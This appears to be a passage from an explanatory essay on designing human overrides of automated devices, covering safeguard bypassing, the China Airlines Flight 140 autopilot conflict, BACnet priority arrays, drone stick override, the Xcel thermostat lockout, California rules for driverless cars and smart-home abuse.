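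People mostly defeat safeguards to get a particular job done. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a reason for doing so, 52.1% named setting up and 51.1% named repair. These jobs often require someone to watch the machine move at close range, and Lüken and colleagues found machines that could not run in some modes unless the operator defeated a safeguard. Neither survey measured false stops, so the evidence that they lead people to defeat safeguards is indirect. But every false stop creates a troubleshooting job, which is the kind of job respondents named most often.

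Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards in companies where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate was 36.8% in companies that tolerated it and 17.9% in the others. Some of that gap may have causes other than managers' tolerance, since small companies were more likely to tolerate defeating safeguards and may differ in other ways. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

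Bypassing can change which of two designs is safer. With yearly tests and 5% shared failures, an "either of two" design misses 0.062% of stops, while two-of-three voting misses 0.086%. But the "either of two" design stops falsely every five years, compared with every 180 years for two-of-three voting. If those extra false stops lead people to bypass the protection for just over two hours a year, the "either of two" design loses its safety advantage.

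The best way to prevent bypassing is to remove the reason for it. For example, a machine can have a setup mode in which it moves slowly and only while someone holds down a button. If a bypass is unavoidable, it should be visible to everyone nearby and end automatically after a set time. On a connected device, a bypass may be just a changed setting. An operator tired of a robot stopping whenever it passes a metal shelf can raise the heartbeat timeout until it no longer stops there.

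### The order of choices

A designer should set the tolerable rate of missed stops first. One who starts with false stops can always eliminate them by making the stop less sensitive, and may not notice the resulting missed stops until someone is hurt. Suppose people need to stop the delivery robot in an emergency once every two years, and its operator will accept one missed stop in 2,000 years of service, or one every 20 years for a fleet of 100 robots. The probability of failure on demand must then be no more than 0.001.

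The designer next chooses the arrangement of channels and how often to test them. If 5% of failures are shared between channels, three designs meet the limit: a single channel tested monthly, or "either of two" or two-of-three voting, both tested yearly. If the shared fraction (β) is 12%, as Hauge and colleagues recommend for shutdown valves, both redundant designs exceed 0.001 with yearly tests and need a test every six months. Leaving a margin is wise because β is often little more than a guess.

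The designer should reduce false stops only after that, using whatever margin is left. Two-of-three voting is the best of the three designs for this, if the robot can carry the extra hardware. When a false stop is itself dangerous, as it can be for an insulin pump or a walking robot, the designer needs firm limits on both missed and false stops and may have to reject designs that meet only one.

The heartbeat follows the same order, because a stop that comes too late is a missed stop. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s must halt within 1.5 m and needs 0.8 m of that to brake. The remaining 0.7 m leaves room for three missed heartbeats but not five. At 1.75 m/s, the robot travels about 0.88 m during five missed heartbeats and brakes in about 0.61 m, so it still stops in time. On a link like the one Cena and colleagues measured, allowing five missed heartbeats instead of three would reduce false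 stops from 54 a day to about one, in exchange for a small loss of speed.

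## Resolving conflicts between human and automatic commands

A person's command can reach the actuator in time and still fail because the automatic controller is working against it. This happened on 26 April 1994, when China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was about to land at Nagoya, Japan. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board and seriously injuring the other seven.

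The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes an accident in which the copilot, flying by hand, accidentally tripped the "go lever". This lever selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away.

| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises at about 1,070 feet, and the aircraft soon levels off |
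| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, still in go-around mode |
| 13–31 | The copilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot trims it up, almost to the limit |
| 43 | The autopilots disengage, but the trim stays where it is |
| 57 | The captain takes over at about 510 feet |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing, thrust rises and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 80 | The stall warning sounds |
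| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The copilot's push moved the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot moved the tailplane itself, which has about three times the elevator's area, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. The longer he held the nose down, the further the autopilot trimmed it up. Disengaging the autopilot stopped its commands but left the tailplane trimmed nose-up. Extra thrust then raised the nose further, because the engines hang below the wings.

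A push of more than 15 kg would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would do so in land and go-around modes. The flight manual warned about this, but the Commission thought the captain might have believed he could keep overriding the autopilot, perhaps from his experience on the Boeing 747. The crew also had little chance of noticing the trim, because the trim wheels were outside their normal view in a dark cockpit and the sound that signals trim movement was suppressed while the autopilot was engaged.

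Similar conflicts had caused three incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and climbed and fell four times before the crew recovered. Airbus responded in June 1993 with a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed the control column with a force of 15 kg. It classed the change as "Recommended", so China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. Airbus reclassified the change as "Mandatory" in December 1994, after the French authorities had ordered the modification.

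The modification would probably have prevented the crash, since the conflict began at about 1,040 feet and the copilot was pushing against strong resistance. Better training might also have prevented it. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every such situation, and asked for a design that allowed for how people think under stress. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) later revised the rules for new designs. Under the current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it.

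Overpowering an automatic controller is risky even when it works. In September 1993, an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti began an automatic go-around, and the pilot held the throttles back by hand. According to the FAA, one lever slipped from his grip during the landing and that engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon, with four minor injuries. An override should therefore disengage the automatic controller from every actuator that affects the same movement, so the person doesn't have to keep overpowering it.

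### Ranking commands with a priority array

When several sources send commands to one actuator, the device needs a rule for choosing among them. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, uses an array of 16 slots, which the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* summarizes. Slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest. Each source writes its command into a slot, and the device obeys the occupied slot with the lowest number:

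*u* = *v*ₖ, where *k* is the smallest number for which *v*ₖ is not empty

If every slot is empty, the device uses a preset value called Relinquish_Default.

*What is a BACnet priority array?*, by Chipkin, a supplier of BACnet products, lists the standard's assignments. Slot 1 is for manual life safety, 2 for automatic life safety, 5 for critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a manual operator. The other slots are available for the building's own uses.

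Consider a damper, a flap that controls how much outside air enters an office. Its default is 20% open.

| Time | Event | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 16 | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | No source has written a command | empty | empty | empty | 20% |
| 07:00 | The daytime schedule starts | empty | empty | 60% | 60% |
| 10:00 | The caretaker opens the damper to clear paint fumes | empty | 100% | 60% | 100% |
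| 18:00 | The night schedule starts | empty | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 18:30 | The fire alarm closes the damper | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 19:15 | Someone resets the alarm, which clears its slot | empty | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 20:00 | The caretaker clears the manual command | empty | empty | 10% | 10% |

Each source issues commands independently of the others. The schedule changes at 18:00 without affecting the caretaker's command, and its new value is ready when the caretaker clears slot 8. But resetting the alarm at 19:15 fully opens the damper because of a command more than nine hours old. If the fire is still smouldering, that could feed it air. The alarm panel should show what each damper will do before anyone resets the alarm.

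Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that a source releases control by writing the special value NULL. Writing zero leaves the slot occupied. If a caretaker tries to restore the damper by setting it to 60%, that command still occupies slot 8, so the night schedule has no effect. A command with no stated priority goes to slot 16. A badly written phone app could therefore overwrite the schedule, yet appear to do nothing while slot 8 is occupied.

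Two people who share slot 8 can also undo each other's work, because each slot holds only one value. If a second caretaker replaces the 100% command with 30% and later clears it, the 100% command doesn't come back. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes restricting slots by user privileges. The next section covers which people should have which priority.

An operator's "off" command in slot 8 has lower priority than the minimum running time in slot 6, which protects motors from frequent starts, so a fan may keep running for a few minutes after someone switches it off. That delay is acceptable when the person wants to save energy, but not when they need to free a trapped sleeve. An emergency stop should therefore cut the fan's power directly instead of going through the priority slots.

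The array also resolves conflicts over only one value at a time. Suppose the caretaker closes the damper to 30% to keep out smoke from a neighbour's bonfire, while a separate controller adjusts the fan to maintain a fixed airflow. The fan speeds up and draws in as much smoky air as before. Both commands follow the array's rules, but the automatic system still defeats the caretaker's intention, much as happened on Flight 140. A single "keep smoke out" command that controls both the damper and the fan would prevent this.

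### When an override should end

A rule that gives a person priority also needs a rule for when that priority ends. There are four common ones.

| The override ends | Suitable use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| When a person cancels it | A machine under repair | The person forgets it |
| At the next scheduled change | A room that is too warm this evening | The automation undoes it almost at once |
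| After a fixed time | Extra ventilation after painting | It ends while people still need it |
| When a condition is met | Ventilation until the fumes clear | A sensor ends it too early or never |

A forgotten override is easy to miss because the device appears to work normally. Suppose the caretaker leaves the damper fully open over a winter weekend, letting in an extra 0.5 m³ of air per second that is 15°C colder than the room. Warming that air takes about 9 kW, or roughly 540 kWh over 60 hours. A daily list of active overrides and who set them would show the override by the next morning.

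If an override ends at the next scheduled change, its length depends on when it starts. It lasts five minutes if the caretaker opens the damper at 17:55, but nearly 13 hours if they open it at 18:05. The rule works even worse with a controller that recalculates its plan every few minutes, because every new plan could count as a scheduled change. Motion-activated lights can cause the same annoyance if someone turns off the lamp to watch a film and it comes back on when they reach for a drink. If a controller keeps cancelling people's choices, they may unplug it.

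When an override lasts a fixed time, the designer can choose that time by weighing the cost of ending too late against the cost of ending too early. If each unnecessary hour costs *w*, each missing hour costs *b*, and nobody cancels or extends the override, the expected cost is lowest when the time is long enough for a fraction *b* / (*b* + *w*) of cases. Suppose a person overrides the ventilation while painting, an hour of needless ventilation costs €2, and avoiding an hour of breathing fumes is worth €18. The fraction is 18/20, so the override should last long enough for nine painting jobs out of ten. A visible countdown and a button to extend it would help with jobs that take longer.

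Ending the override when a condition is met fits its purpose more closely, but it relies on a sensor. A fume sensor near an open window could end the ventilation too soon, while one stuck at a high reading would never end it. Adding a maximum time limits the damage from a stuck sensor.

A timer, schedule or sensor is unsuitable for ending a stop that protects someone inside or under a machine, because it may not be able to detect whether a technician has finished.

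### Why a stored deadline survives a crash

An override that ends after a fixed time can become permanent if the software restarts. *Automation not triggering after HA restart when using “for” duration*, a forum post about the home automation software Home Assistant, describes a machine that started at noon and should have stopped after 30 minutes. Home Assistant restarted at about 12:12, the countdown disappeared, and the machine kept running. In *WTH Timers reseted for automation when I restart HA*, another user reported that a restart cancelled the two-hour shut-off for a boiler. According to a reply, editing an automation can have the same effect because the software then reloads all automations.

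These countdowns existed only in working memory, which a restart erases. *How to make trigger with "for" work through HA restart?* quotes advice to save the target time and act on that. If the device stores "stop at 12:30" on disk and restarts at 12:12, it can compare the saved time with the clock and calculate that 18 minutes remain.

If the software is down from 12:25 to 12:40, an instruction to act at exactly 12:30 will never run. The software must therefore check at startup whether the deadline has already passed. It should save the deadline before it starts the machine, so that a crash between the two steps leaves a harmless unused deadline rather than a machine running without one. A cheap device that resets its clock to 1970 after a power cut would calculate that the deadline was decades away, so it should keep a boiler off until it has obtained the correct time.

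A restart can also erase the override. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that every slot in the priority array becomes empty when a device restarts. If a technician is using a command to hold a damper in position while working with a hand between its blades, a brief power cut could return control to the schedule. Operators should test any stored override they rely on by cutting the power, and anyone reaching into the mechanism should first physically disconnect the actuator.

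### Detecting an override from a person's movements

Some devices infer from a person's actions that the person wants control. This saves time in an emergency, because a drone pilot who sees a tree ahead can move the sticks without first finding a mode switch. But the device needs a threshold to separate deliberate movements from accidental ones.

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has changed which stick movements let a pilot override it. An older edition of its *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* page describes a threshold based on how far the stick moves. According to the release notes for version 1.18, the threshold is now based on how fast the stick moves, so a stick resting slightly off centre no longer triggers an override by accident. The default threshold is one unit of stick travel per second. According to the current edition of the page, moving the stick half its range from centre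 in about half a second is enough to take control.

The table applies that default to four movements and compares it with an invented distance threshold of 30%.

| Stick movement from centre | Speed per second | Distance rule | Speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests at 35% | 0 | False takeover | No takeover |
| To 50% in 0.4 s, to avoid a tree | 1.25 | Takeover | Takeover |
| To 100% in 2 s, by a cautious pilot | 0.5 | Takeover | Missed takeover |
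| To 40% in 0.2 s, when someone bumps the remote | 2 | False takeover | Probably a false takeover |

The speed rule removes a common cause of false takeovers but can miss real ones. A pilot who slowly pushes the stick to its limit gets no response, despite clearly intending to take over. Lowering the speed threshold would detect that movement but make small twitches more likely to interrupt a flight. Accepting either a fast movement or a large one held for a second would detect both kinds of input, but a badly trimmed stick would cause some false takeovers. A separate mode switch is still necessary because no threshold will detect every pilot's attempt to take over.

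The action must also have the same effect whenever people are likely to use it. On fixed-wing aircraft, PX4 ignores stick movement during autonomous flight. An older PX4 guide describes a pause of several seconds before most automatic emergency responses, during which the pilot can intervene by switching modes but not by moving the sticks. A pilot used to ordinary multicopter flight could easily push the stick and wrongly expect to take control. Flight 140's captain may have made a similar mistake about what force on the controls would do.

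Software updates can also change the rule. According to PX4, loading a settings file saved from version 1.17 into version 1.18 does not carry over the old override setting. Stick override could therefore be enabled again on a drone whose owner had disabled it. Operators should test a takeover at a safe height after every update.

Two people may also try to fly the same drone, one with a radio transmitter and the other with a joystick connected to a computer. PX4's *Manual Control* offers several rules for choosing which controller to use. One keeps the first valid controller until the drone restarts, which prevents a surprise switch but shuts out a backup if the first controller fails. Another ranks the controllers, so turning on a higher-ranked one can immediately take control from the person flying. A third switches controllers only when the current one becomes invalid, which seems the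 best default for two equally trusted pilots.

### Handing control back

Hand-back is the return of control from the person to the automatic controller. It is dangerous because the device's situation has changed since the takeover, and the controller's next action may differ from what the person expects.

The device must show who is in control and what the automatic controller is set to do. For aircraft, the regulations in the eCFR require an indication of the current mode, including any changes the system makes by itself, and the position of a selector switch does not count. Pilots need to know what the system is doing, which may differ from what someone selected. The rules also require a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages. A household robot could meet the same need with a light, visible to everyone in the room, that distinguishes "you are steering" from "paused" and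 "cleaning will resume".

The controller's settings also have to match the present state of the device. Many controllers add up past errors so that they can correct a persistent one. A heating controller, for example, might open a radiator valve by

*u* = *K* × *e* + *I*

where *e* is how far the room is below its set point, *K* is 10 percentage points per degree, and *I* is a running total that grows by 0.5 points per degree each minute. Suppose a person closes the valve for an hour in a room that is 2°C too cold. If the controller keeps counting, *I* grows from zero to 60. On hand-back, the command is 10 × 2 + 60 = 80%, and the valve jumps from closed to almost fully open.

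To avoid the jump, the controller should keep adjusting *I* during the override so that its own command equals the person's. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Here it means *I* = 0 − 20 = −20, so after hand-back the valve starts closed and opens by one percentage point a minute. On Flight 140, the tailplane's position was the equivalent of *I*. It kept accumulating during the conflict, and nothing reset it when the autopilot disengaged.

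When control passes from the automatic system to a person, the person's controls also need matching. PX4 warns pilots to raise the throttle stick above zero before switching to a manual mode, or the drone will crash, and recommends centring the sticks first. Software could refuse the switch while the throttle is at zero, but a pilot might need manual control urgently because the automatic controller has failed, so a loud warning is probably safer.

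Finally, returning control to the automatic system should require a deliberate act. When a pilot takes over a multicopter by moving the sticks, PX4 normally switches to Position mode, in which releasing the sticks makes the drone brake and hover. The mission resumes only when someone selects Mission mode again. This is a good design because a person may release the sticks after dropping the controller or getting distracted, without wanting the mission to continue.

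Even when a pilot deliberately hands back control, the drone may do something unexpected. After an ordinary pause, it flies from its current position towards the waypoint it was approaching before the pause. If the pilot took over to steer round a crane, the new path could lead back into it. If the drone was taking survey photographs, it first returns to the last waypoint it passed and repeats that leg. If someone uploaded a new mission during the pause, the drone starts with the first item of that mission. The control app should draw the path the drone is about to fly and ask the pilot to confirm it before the automatic controller takes over again.

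## Deciding who may use the override

A priority array determines which command takes effect, but someone has to decide who may write to each slot. Eight parties can have a claim on a connected device. The owner paid for it and may be liable for the harm it does. Occupants and passengers live with it or ride in it. Bystanders can be hurt by it, though they never agreed to its presence. Emergency workers may need it out of the way to reach someone. A fleet operator runs many such devices and is responsible for them, and the manufacturer knows their defects. An electricity utility has to keep the grid in balance, and the state is responsible for public safety.

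None of these claims justifies complete control, so it helps to divide control into four powers. Stopping puts the device in its safe state, and moving lets a person reposition it. Restarting lets the automatic controller resume. Reconfiguring changes the device's settings, limits or software. The table lists proposed holders of each power over a device that is safest when stopped, such as a delivery robot or a parked driverless car.

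| Party | Stop | Move | Restart | Reconfigure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, with a view of it | Yes, unless someone else's stop is in force | Yes, within safety limits |
| Occupant or passenger | Yes, but a moving car pulls over first | To get free or get out | After their own stop | Comfort settings |
| Bystander | Yes, with a control on the device | To free someone | No | No |
| Emergency worker | Yes | Yes | No | Temporary no-go areas |
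| Fleet operator | Yes | Yes, with a view of it | Yes, after a check | Yes, within approved limits |
| Manufacturer | For a dangerous defect | No | After its own stop, once it has fixed the defect | Updates that the owner accepts |
| Utility | Partly, under a contract | No | After its own stop | For a few hours, within agreed limits |
| State | By order to the operator | By order to the operator | No, it only lifts its order | By making rules |

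Owners get the most control because they deal with the consequences of an unnecessary stop and usually know what the device is for. But an owner who is elsewhere can't see whether someone's hand is caught in the mechanism, so if another person stops the device, it has to stay stopped until someone has checked it. Safety limits also apply to the owner, because other people share the risk.

Passengers need a stop control because they are physically at risk. In a car, it should make the vehicle pull over at the next safe place instead of halting at once. Bystanders need a control on the device and a way to free a trapped person, such as a gripper that opens by hand. They shouldn't restart or reconfigure anything, since they rarely know why the device stopped and nobody can hold them accountable.

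Emergency workers need to be able to do more than stop a car, because a stopped car can still block a fire engine. They should leave restarting it to the fleet operator, who can check whether the sensors still work. This check matters because the operator, who has all four powers, also has the strongest financial reason to restart too soon.

A manufacturer may have to stop a device with a dangerous battery. It then owes the owner an explanation and a way to object, and the owner of the disabled iLife vacuum received neither. It has no comparable reason to steer the device, and a permanent remote connection creates its own risks, as the dispute over remote access to buses in the next section shows. A utility's interest is in how much electricity a device uses and when, so it needs only partial, temporary control. The state should act through orders to the operator, because an order leaves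 a record that a court can review and a stop button in a government office might not.

### Why restarting needs more authority than stopping

In the table, more people may stop a device than restart it. The expected-loss test supports this. Suppose a needless stop costs a delivery robot's operator €5, and an injury would cost €20,000. Stopping is right when the chance of an injury exceeds 5 / 20,005, or about one in 4,000. A passer-by who sees a child near the wheels can easily judge the risk to be higher than that.

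The same threshold applies to restarting the robot. Someone who finds it standing still an hour later should restart it only if the chance that danger remains is below one in 4,000, and a stranger has no way to know that. Because doubt is a reason both to stop the robot and to leave it stopped, a person needs to know much less to stop it than to restart it.

When several people have stopped a machine, one person's permission to restart shouldn't cancel the others' stops. Factories often have each worker put a personal padlock on the power switch, so the machine can't start until the last lock comes off. A connected device could record each stop separately and stay still until everyone who stopped it has cleared their own stop, or until someone has inspected the device.

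The principle fails for devices that are safest when running. A passer-by should not be able to switch off a hospital ventilator, though many people should be able to switch it back on. The principle also needs care when stopping a device could leave someone vulnerable. A button on the outside of a driverless car would let a stranger trap the passenger. People can already halt such a car by standing in front of it, but only for as long as they stay there. An outside button could be limited to preventing a stopped car from moving until a remote operator has checked the scene.

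More people should be able to put a device into its safe state than to take it out. For a factory press, that means more people should be able to stop it than start it. For air conditioning in a heat wave, it can mean the reverse, because the people indoors depend on the cooling.

### The Colorado thermostat lockout

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers in Colorado for hours, so they could not turn up their air conditioning, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. All of them had joined AC Rewards, a programme that pays customers to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand is high. Customers could normally cancel an adjustment, and this was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had blocked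 them from doing so.

Tony Talarico was trying to cool his partner's home in Arvada when he found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Talarico had overridden similar messages before and did not know that Xcel could stop him from doing so. He also disputed the word "emergency", which to him meant a danger to life such as a massive wildfire. He objected to losing control of a thermostat in his own house, even if it happened very rarely.

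Xcel's Emmett Romine replied that customers had chosen to join, in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. He called the result briefly uncomfortable but very helpful to everyone. Comanche 3, a power plant in Pueblo, had failed suddenly, and an Xcel vice president told CPR News (2022) that this left no time to notify customers.

Utilities have a good argument for being able to refuse thermostat overrides in a real emergency, provided that customers have agreed to it, because the alternative may be a blackout. Supply and demand on a grid must always match. O'Connor (2026), in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that a mismatch can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts, and that utilities may use short rolling blackouts in an emergency to prevent something worse. A household that overrides its thermostat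 gets all the benefit of the cooling and bears almost none of that risk.

The agreement was weaker than Romine suggested. TheBlaze quotes a programme description under which customers could opt out "at any time". According to the next sentence, however, system emergencies might on rare occasions cause "a control event that cannot be overridden". A customer who read only the first statement would have had good reason to feel misled.

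Terms that Xcel Energy drew up for Minnesota, which appear in a 2019 regulatory docket, are much clearer. Customers can leave voluntary events at any time but can't leave mandatory ones. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, meaning that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected needs. The company's customer programme therefore can't decide alone that there is an emergency. Xcel must also notify customers by email.

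An undated enrolment page for Xcel Energy's programme, which covers Colorado, promises that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". Xcel locked customers out of their thermostats in 2022, so either it has since given up that power or the promise is wrong. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) describes a Colorado woman whose thermostat the programme kept from going below 79°F, although this may have happened during the 2022 lockout. The question still matters to customers because, as O'Connor notes, Xcel has recently projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to rely partly on programmes of this kind.

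### What household overrides cost

Programmes that allow overrides can still save a lot of electricity. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) covers an Ontario programme that averaged about 139,000 participants during its 2024 events. Between 14% and 33% opted out of each event, and more did so on hotter days. The evaluators randomly divided a smaller group of volunteers in two and adjusted the thermostats of only one half during each event. The adjustment saved an average of 0.59 kW per thermostat, even though some of those households opted out. Across the whole programme, that came to 82 MW.

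The savings that the programmes lose to overrides are harder to establish. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* (2022) modelled 403 thermostats in a Southern California programme in 2019. About 15% of participants overrode each event, which halved the savings. In the last hour of an event, the homes used more electricity for cooling than if nobody had taken part. The programme's reliability contribution, a measure of how much planners can count on it when supplies are tight, fell from 34% to 25%.

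But Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation*, cite a study of the same season in California which found that 14.8% of participants opted out and that the savings fell by the same percentage. The difference could depend on what happens after an override. If a fraction *f* of households override, each cooperating household saves *s*, and each overriding household uses *e* more than it normally would, the share of savings lost is

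*f* × (1 + *e* / *s*)

If households that override go back to normal use, *e* is zero and a 15% override rate reduces the savings by 15%. For the savings to fall by half, *e* must be 2.3 times *s*. If *s* is 0.6 kW, each overriding household would have to use 1.4 kW more than normal.

Some extra use is likely, because the air conditioner must cool a house that has warmed up. In their own trial in 63 California homes, Bourg and colleagues found that people who opted out set the temperature about a degree beyond where it had been before the event. Still, 1.4 kW is a lot to sustain for a whole event, so the usual loss may be between 15% and 50%. Other evidence supports the upper part of that range. Méndez, Meier and colleagues, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, cite earlier research in which overrides eliminated nearly half of the potential savings, and *Motivations and Actions of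 Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that up to 30% of households override.

Published rates may also be too low, because utilities remove customers who opt out often. Xcel's Minnesota terms reserve the right to do this.

Blocking overrides would recover the lost savings but drive some customers away. One of the two thermostat brands in Bourg and colleagues' trial lets the programme's operator block them, although the researchers left that feature off. If overrides reduce savings by 15%, a ban increases the total only if it drives away less than 15% of participants, but if they reduce savings by half, it could drive away up to half before the total fell. Utility Dive reports a survey in which 29% of would-be participants worried about someone else controlling their thermostat. Not all of them would refuse to join, and those who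 did might be the people most likely to override, whose absence would reduce savings least. But the figure is high enough that a permanent ban could easily reduce the total savings.

A ban on overrides is easier to defend if it applies only in emergencies. As a rough estimate for Colorado, suppose each locked thermostat saved 0.7 kW, a little more than in Ontario because nobody could opt out. The 22,000 thermostats would then have saved about 15 MW, and allowing overrides would have reduced that by between 2.3 and 7.7 MW. Homes in the Ontario study used an average of 1.84 kW during events when nobody adjusted their thermostats. At that rate, Xcel would have had to cut off power to between 1,300 and 4,200 homes to make up the difference.

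If 15% of customers would have used an override, the lockout held about 3,300 households to a temperature they didn't want. That is similar to the number of homes it might have saved from a blackout, and a blackout is worse because it also cuts off lights, refrigerators and medical equipment. By this comparison, the lockout was the better choice only if a blackout was otherwise likely. If the chance of a blackout was one in ten, the lockout would have held 3,300 households to an unwanted temperature to spare an expected 130 to 420 from losing power.

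For ordinary events, making an override cost money works better than forbidding it. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions* notes that people who override may forfeit their payment. A household with a sick child can then still cool the house, while one that is only slightly warm has a reason to wait. Even an emergency lockout should exempt people whose health depends on cooling, and the air conditioner should still run whenever the indoor temperature exceeds a set maximum.

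Utilities can also give people less reason to override. Méndez and colleagues note that the size of the temperature change helps predict when people override. Frequent commands also seem to annoy people. In one test, Bourg and colleagues sent a new setting every hour, with up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed every command on any test day.

### Emergency workers and driverless cars in California

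A firefighter who needs to control an empty car has no agreement with its owner and no time to make one. California Vehicle Code section 38751, reproduced by FindLaw, gives emergency workers three ways to control autonomous vehicles that operate without a human operator on board. It took effect on 1 July 2026.

The first is to contact a remote operator. The company must run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and a person who knows the vehicles' situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that connects nearby officials to such a person just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

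Police and firefighters can also use any override system inside the vehicle that lets someone present move it. The company must give them access in an emergency and train them to use it. The section doesn't require every car to have such a system, and it doesn't give this access to paramedics, who may also need to clear a path.

Finally, an official can send an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area the cars must leave or avoid. The company must pass the message to its fleet within two minutes. The message must include how long the restriction will last, so the restriction ends automatically unless an official extends it.

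The 30-second limit covers only the wait for an answer, and the section sets no deadline for the car to stop or move. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 335 m in 30 seconds, so the call is useful when a car is blocking a street but too slow when one is about to hit somebody. The two-minute limit runs until the company issues its direction. In that time the same car could drive 1.3 km, and it could well enter the area after an official has closed it. A remote operator can also help only a limited number of cars at once, which became a problem in the San Francisco blackout described later.

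A no-go area could also harm people it is meant to protect. During an evacuation, residents without cars might need a robotaxi to collect them, and section 38751 has no exception for that. An official who closes an area should be able to let particular vehicles in.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test driverless vehicles to publish a plan for emergency workers. It must explain how to:

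- tell whether the car is in autonomous mode, switch that mode off and confirm that it is off
- disconnect the electrical power
- find passengers and help them out
- move the car out of traffic, with or without the remote staff

Confirming that autonomous mode is off is especially important because a firefighter may otherwise stand in front of a stopped car that could start moving again. The company must also describe its safeguards for a lost communication link and review its training for emergency workers at least once a year.

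Passengers get much less control. The DMV defines a passenger as someone with "no role in the operation" of the vehicle. A car designed for passenger service must give them a way to talk to remote staff if a failure puts anyone in danger, but their safety then depends on the connection. A control that makes the car pull over without remote help would be safer.

Trucks and other goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the requirements for a voice device and access to in-vehicle overrides, but they still need the telephone line. The company must certify that remote staff will not move such a vehicle during an inspection or traffic stop unless an officer tells them to. This applies the rule about restarting, because the officer's stop holds until the officer lifts it.

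If testing poses an imminent hazard, the California DMV must restrict or suspend the company's permit immediately. In other cases, it gives 15 days' notice before a suspension. To resume, the company must explain how it fixed the problem, and it can demand a hearing. A restriction can reduce the number of cars, their hours or the area where they operate. A company whose cars violate an emergency no-go area may also face restrictions or suspension, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

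Courts or legislators could still change these rules. The law firm Covington notes that the required voice device and self-driving indicator light may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. It also reports that the California Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, has vowed legal action against the regulations.

### Shared homes

In a shared home, one person's override may take control away from someone else. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people living in smart homes with more than one user. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most participants had themselves driven the adoption of the devices, so the study gives only a limited view of other residents' experience.

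Suppose one flatmate sets the heating to 19°C and another sets it to 23°C. If the latest command wins, whoever has the app has an advantage because they can change the temperature from bed. A wall control that needs no account can reduce this advantage. The household can also agree on a range, say 19 to 22°C, that no single person can change. This won't settle the argument, but it limits how far either flatmate can move the temperature.

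A contract with an outside company can make the imbalance worse. Xcel's Minnesota terms require the customer to "reasonably attempt to restrict access by others" to the thermostat. This may help prevent tampering, but it makes one member of the household responsible for limiting the others' access. By accepting the $25 a year, that person also commits everyone else in the home to the mandatory events.

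The imbalance is dangerous when one partner abuses the other. In a 2018 article for the New York Times, *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, Nellie Bowles drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched itself off after she had turned it on. Another found that the code for her front door lock changed every day. The interviews can't show how common such abuse is, but they show that an abuser can use ordinary remote controls without breaking into anything.

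Giving priority to the person who is physically present would help someone whose former partner has moved out but kept the app, but not someone who still lives with the abuser or whom the abuser has locked out from inside. Limiting which commands can be sent remotely protects more people. No remote command should be able to stop a person from leaving. Someone who is away could be allowed to turn an oven off but not on, and to raise the heating in a cold house but not switch it off.

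People also need a way to remove someone else's access. A reset button on the device would let anyone in the home disconnect every remote account, including those of an absent abuser. But an abuser who lives there could press it too, so the reset must leave the wall controls working for everyone. Removing an account may also alert and provoke its owner, so the device should show people who has access before they remove anyone. They can then choose a safe time.

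A log of commands can help prove harassment, but a controlling partner could also use it to work out when someone was at home. The device should record which account changed a setting and when, but not people's movements, and should delete entries after a few weeks unless someone saves them as evidence.

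## Protecting remote stops from attack and misuse

A remote stop is a stop command sent over a network by someone who is not at the device. An extortionist who steals a password could use it to halt a whole fleet, and so could a government that pressures the manufacturer.

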